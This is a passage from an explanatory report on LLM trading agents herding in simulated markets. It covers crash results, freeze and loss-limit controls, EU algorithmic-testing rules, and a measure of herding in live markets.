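The freeze triggers when the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its one-minute changes in a calm market. In the simulation, that is only about 16 cents, little more than one agent's sale moves the price, so the agents can trigger the freeze themselves. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With that threshold and the loss limits, every shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

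False halts would probably be more common in a real market, where large price moves occur much more often than in the simulation's bell-shaped noise. Each stock that Joulin and colleagues studied had about six or seven jumps of comparable size a day. If half were falls, a freeze like this one would stop an agent about three times a day, for half an hour in all. That is a minor problem for someone who holds shares for months, but a serious one for a market maker.

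A separate test used a real event, an 8% fall in fundamental value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

This is encouraging, because the obvious objection to a freeze is that it stops agents from responding to true news. But the test hardly needs agents to respond, because the value traders act on the new value and have unlimited money, so they adjust the price themselves. The price might take much longer to adjust in a market where most traders used such a freeze. An agent that relies on the freeze also still doesn't know whether there was a real event, even though it has prevented some damage.

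### Speed, variety and timing

The outside crash got worse when agents made decisions more often. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it deepened to 24.6% when they decided every two minutes and 35.9% when they decided every minute. They sold earlier in the crash, before the value traders had absorbed much of the selling. The freeze and loss limits still kept the crash close to its size without agents.

Mixing the three models did little to prevent a headline crash, because all three sold on the headline. The market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Mixing helped more in the outside crash, which reached only 12.8% with 400 agents because a third of them followed Luna and didn't sell on price moves.

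Giving the agents different instructions had mixed effects. With five investor types, from a long-term saver to a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a headline crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 still caused one every time. Some Luna agents acted as momentum traders, and 400 Luna agents with this mix turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run, which Luna agents had never done with a single neutral prompt.

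Giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes made the biggest difference. With that change, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. These results fit Kohli's finding that spreading out sales reduces forced selling, but here spreading them out mainly raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

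That number also depends on how much trading the market can absorb. In every run, 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep. This is about 1% of the accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026 as belonging to customers with trading agents. But a crash like the simulated one would require all of those agents to trade the same stock and respond in the same way.

### How far the results apply to real markets

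The simulation has one asset, so it can't show a cascade spreading between markets. Its agents are much simpler than real ones, which may search for other sources, remember earlier reports or divide work between several models. The three models are small and fast, and stronger models might be less likely to treat an unsourced headline as true. Fundamental value stays fixed except in the single test with true bad news, so the study provides much more evidence about false alarms than about missed events.

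The value traders also make recoveries too easy, because they know the right price and never run out of money. But the market has no human momentum traders or funds facing margin calls, which could make a crash worse. Wang and Saxena say the agent counts describe a thinly traded stock, and suggest adjusting the ABIDES simulator to match a real stock's order book. The ranking of the controls is probably more reliable than the counts, because the freeze and loss limits worked in all 15 versions of the market they tried.

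A tester might try to make the crowd more realistic by telling LLM agents to behave like particular investors. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*. They simulated a year of trading in five US stocks with 32 agents, half of which were told to lean towards following the majority. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between basing its trades on companies' financial accounts and basing them on price patterns.

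The instruction to follow the majority had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four models. Even that result is weak, because the study made 16 comparisons and one could easily reach significance by chance. An instruction to avoid accepting losses worked in all four. Testers should therefore measure whether their simulated traders herd, since a population may pass a test only because its traders were too independent.

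### What European rules require

Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must already test their programs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm's methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions" and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test for both in an environment separate from live trading. Before deploying the algorithm, the firm must also set limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of assets and trading venues it uses.

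Each year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls can withstand higher order volumes or market stress. Under non-binding guidance from ESMA (2026), systems should cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. ESMA also recommends that firms consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. This advice suits LLM agents well, because a provider can update a model without the trading firm changing anything.

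Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584, which sets the rules for trading venues, requires members of a venue to certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading and to explain how they did so. The venue must offer a realistic simulator or special test securities, but members may use other methods. The venue doesn't have to check whether the tests were adequate or what they showed.

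These rules make each firm responsible for its own algorithms, and none of them explicitly requires a test of many firms' agents together. A program could handle twice the usual volume and still sell at the same moment as hundreds of others. A firm can run many copies of its own agent, but it can't obtain its competitors' programs. A venue is better placed to run a joint test, because it could let several firms connect their agents to its simulator without revealing how the agents work.

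### The missing evidence from live markets

Researchers have not yet shown how much trading agents herd in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that measures of herding exist, but none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by agents. Most of the evidence on how agents affect one another comes from simulations.

One established measure, which Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed for fund managers, compares the share of traders selling an asset with what would be normal:

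herding = |share selling − usual share| − the gap expected by chance

Suppose 20 agents trade a stock and 16 of them sell, when about half usually would. The gap is 30 percentage points. If the agents acted independently, chance would produce an average gap of about 9 points, so the herding measure is the remaining 21 points.

A broker that knows which accounts agents control could calculate this measure from its own records. But a high value could also mean that the agents all responded correctly to a real event, so researchers would need to calculate it separately for price moves that turned out to have no real cause.
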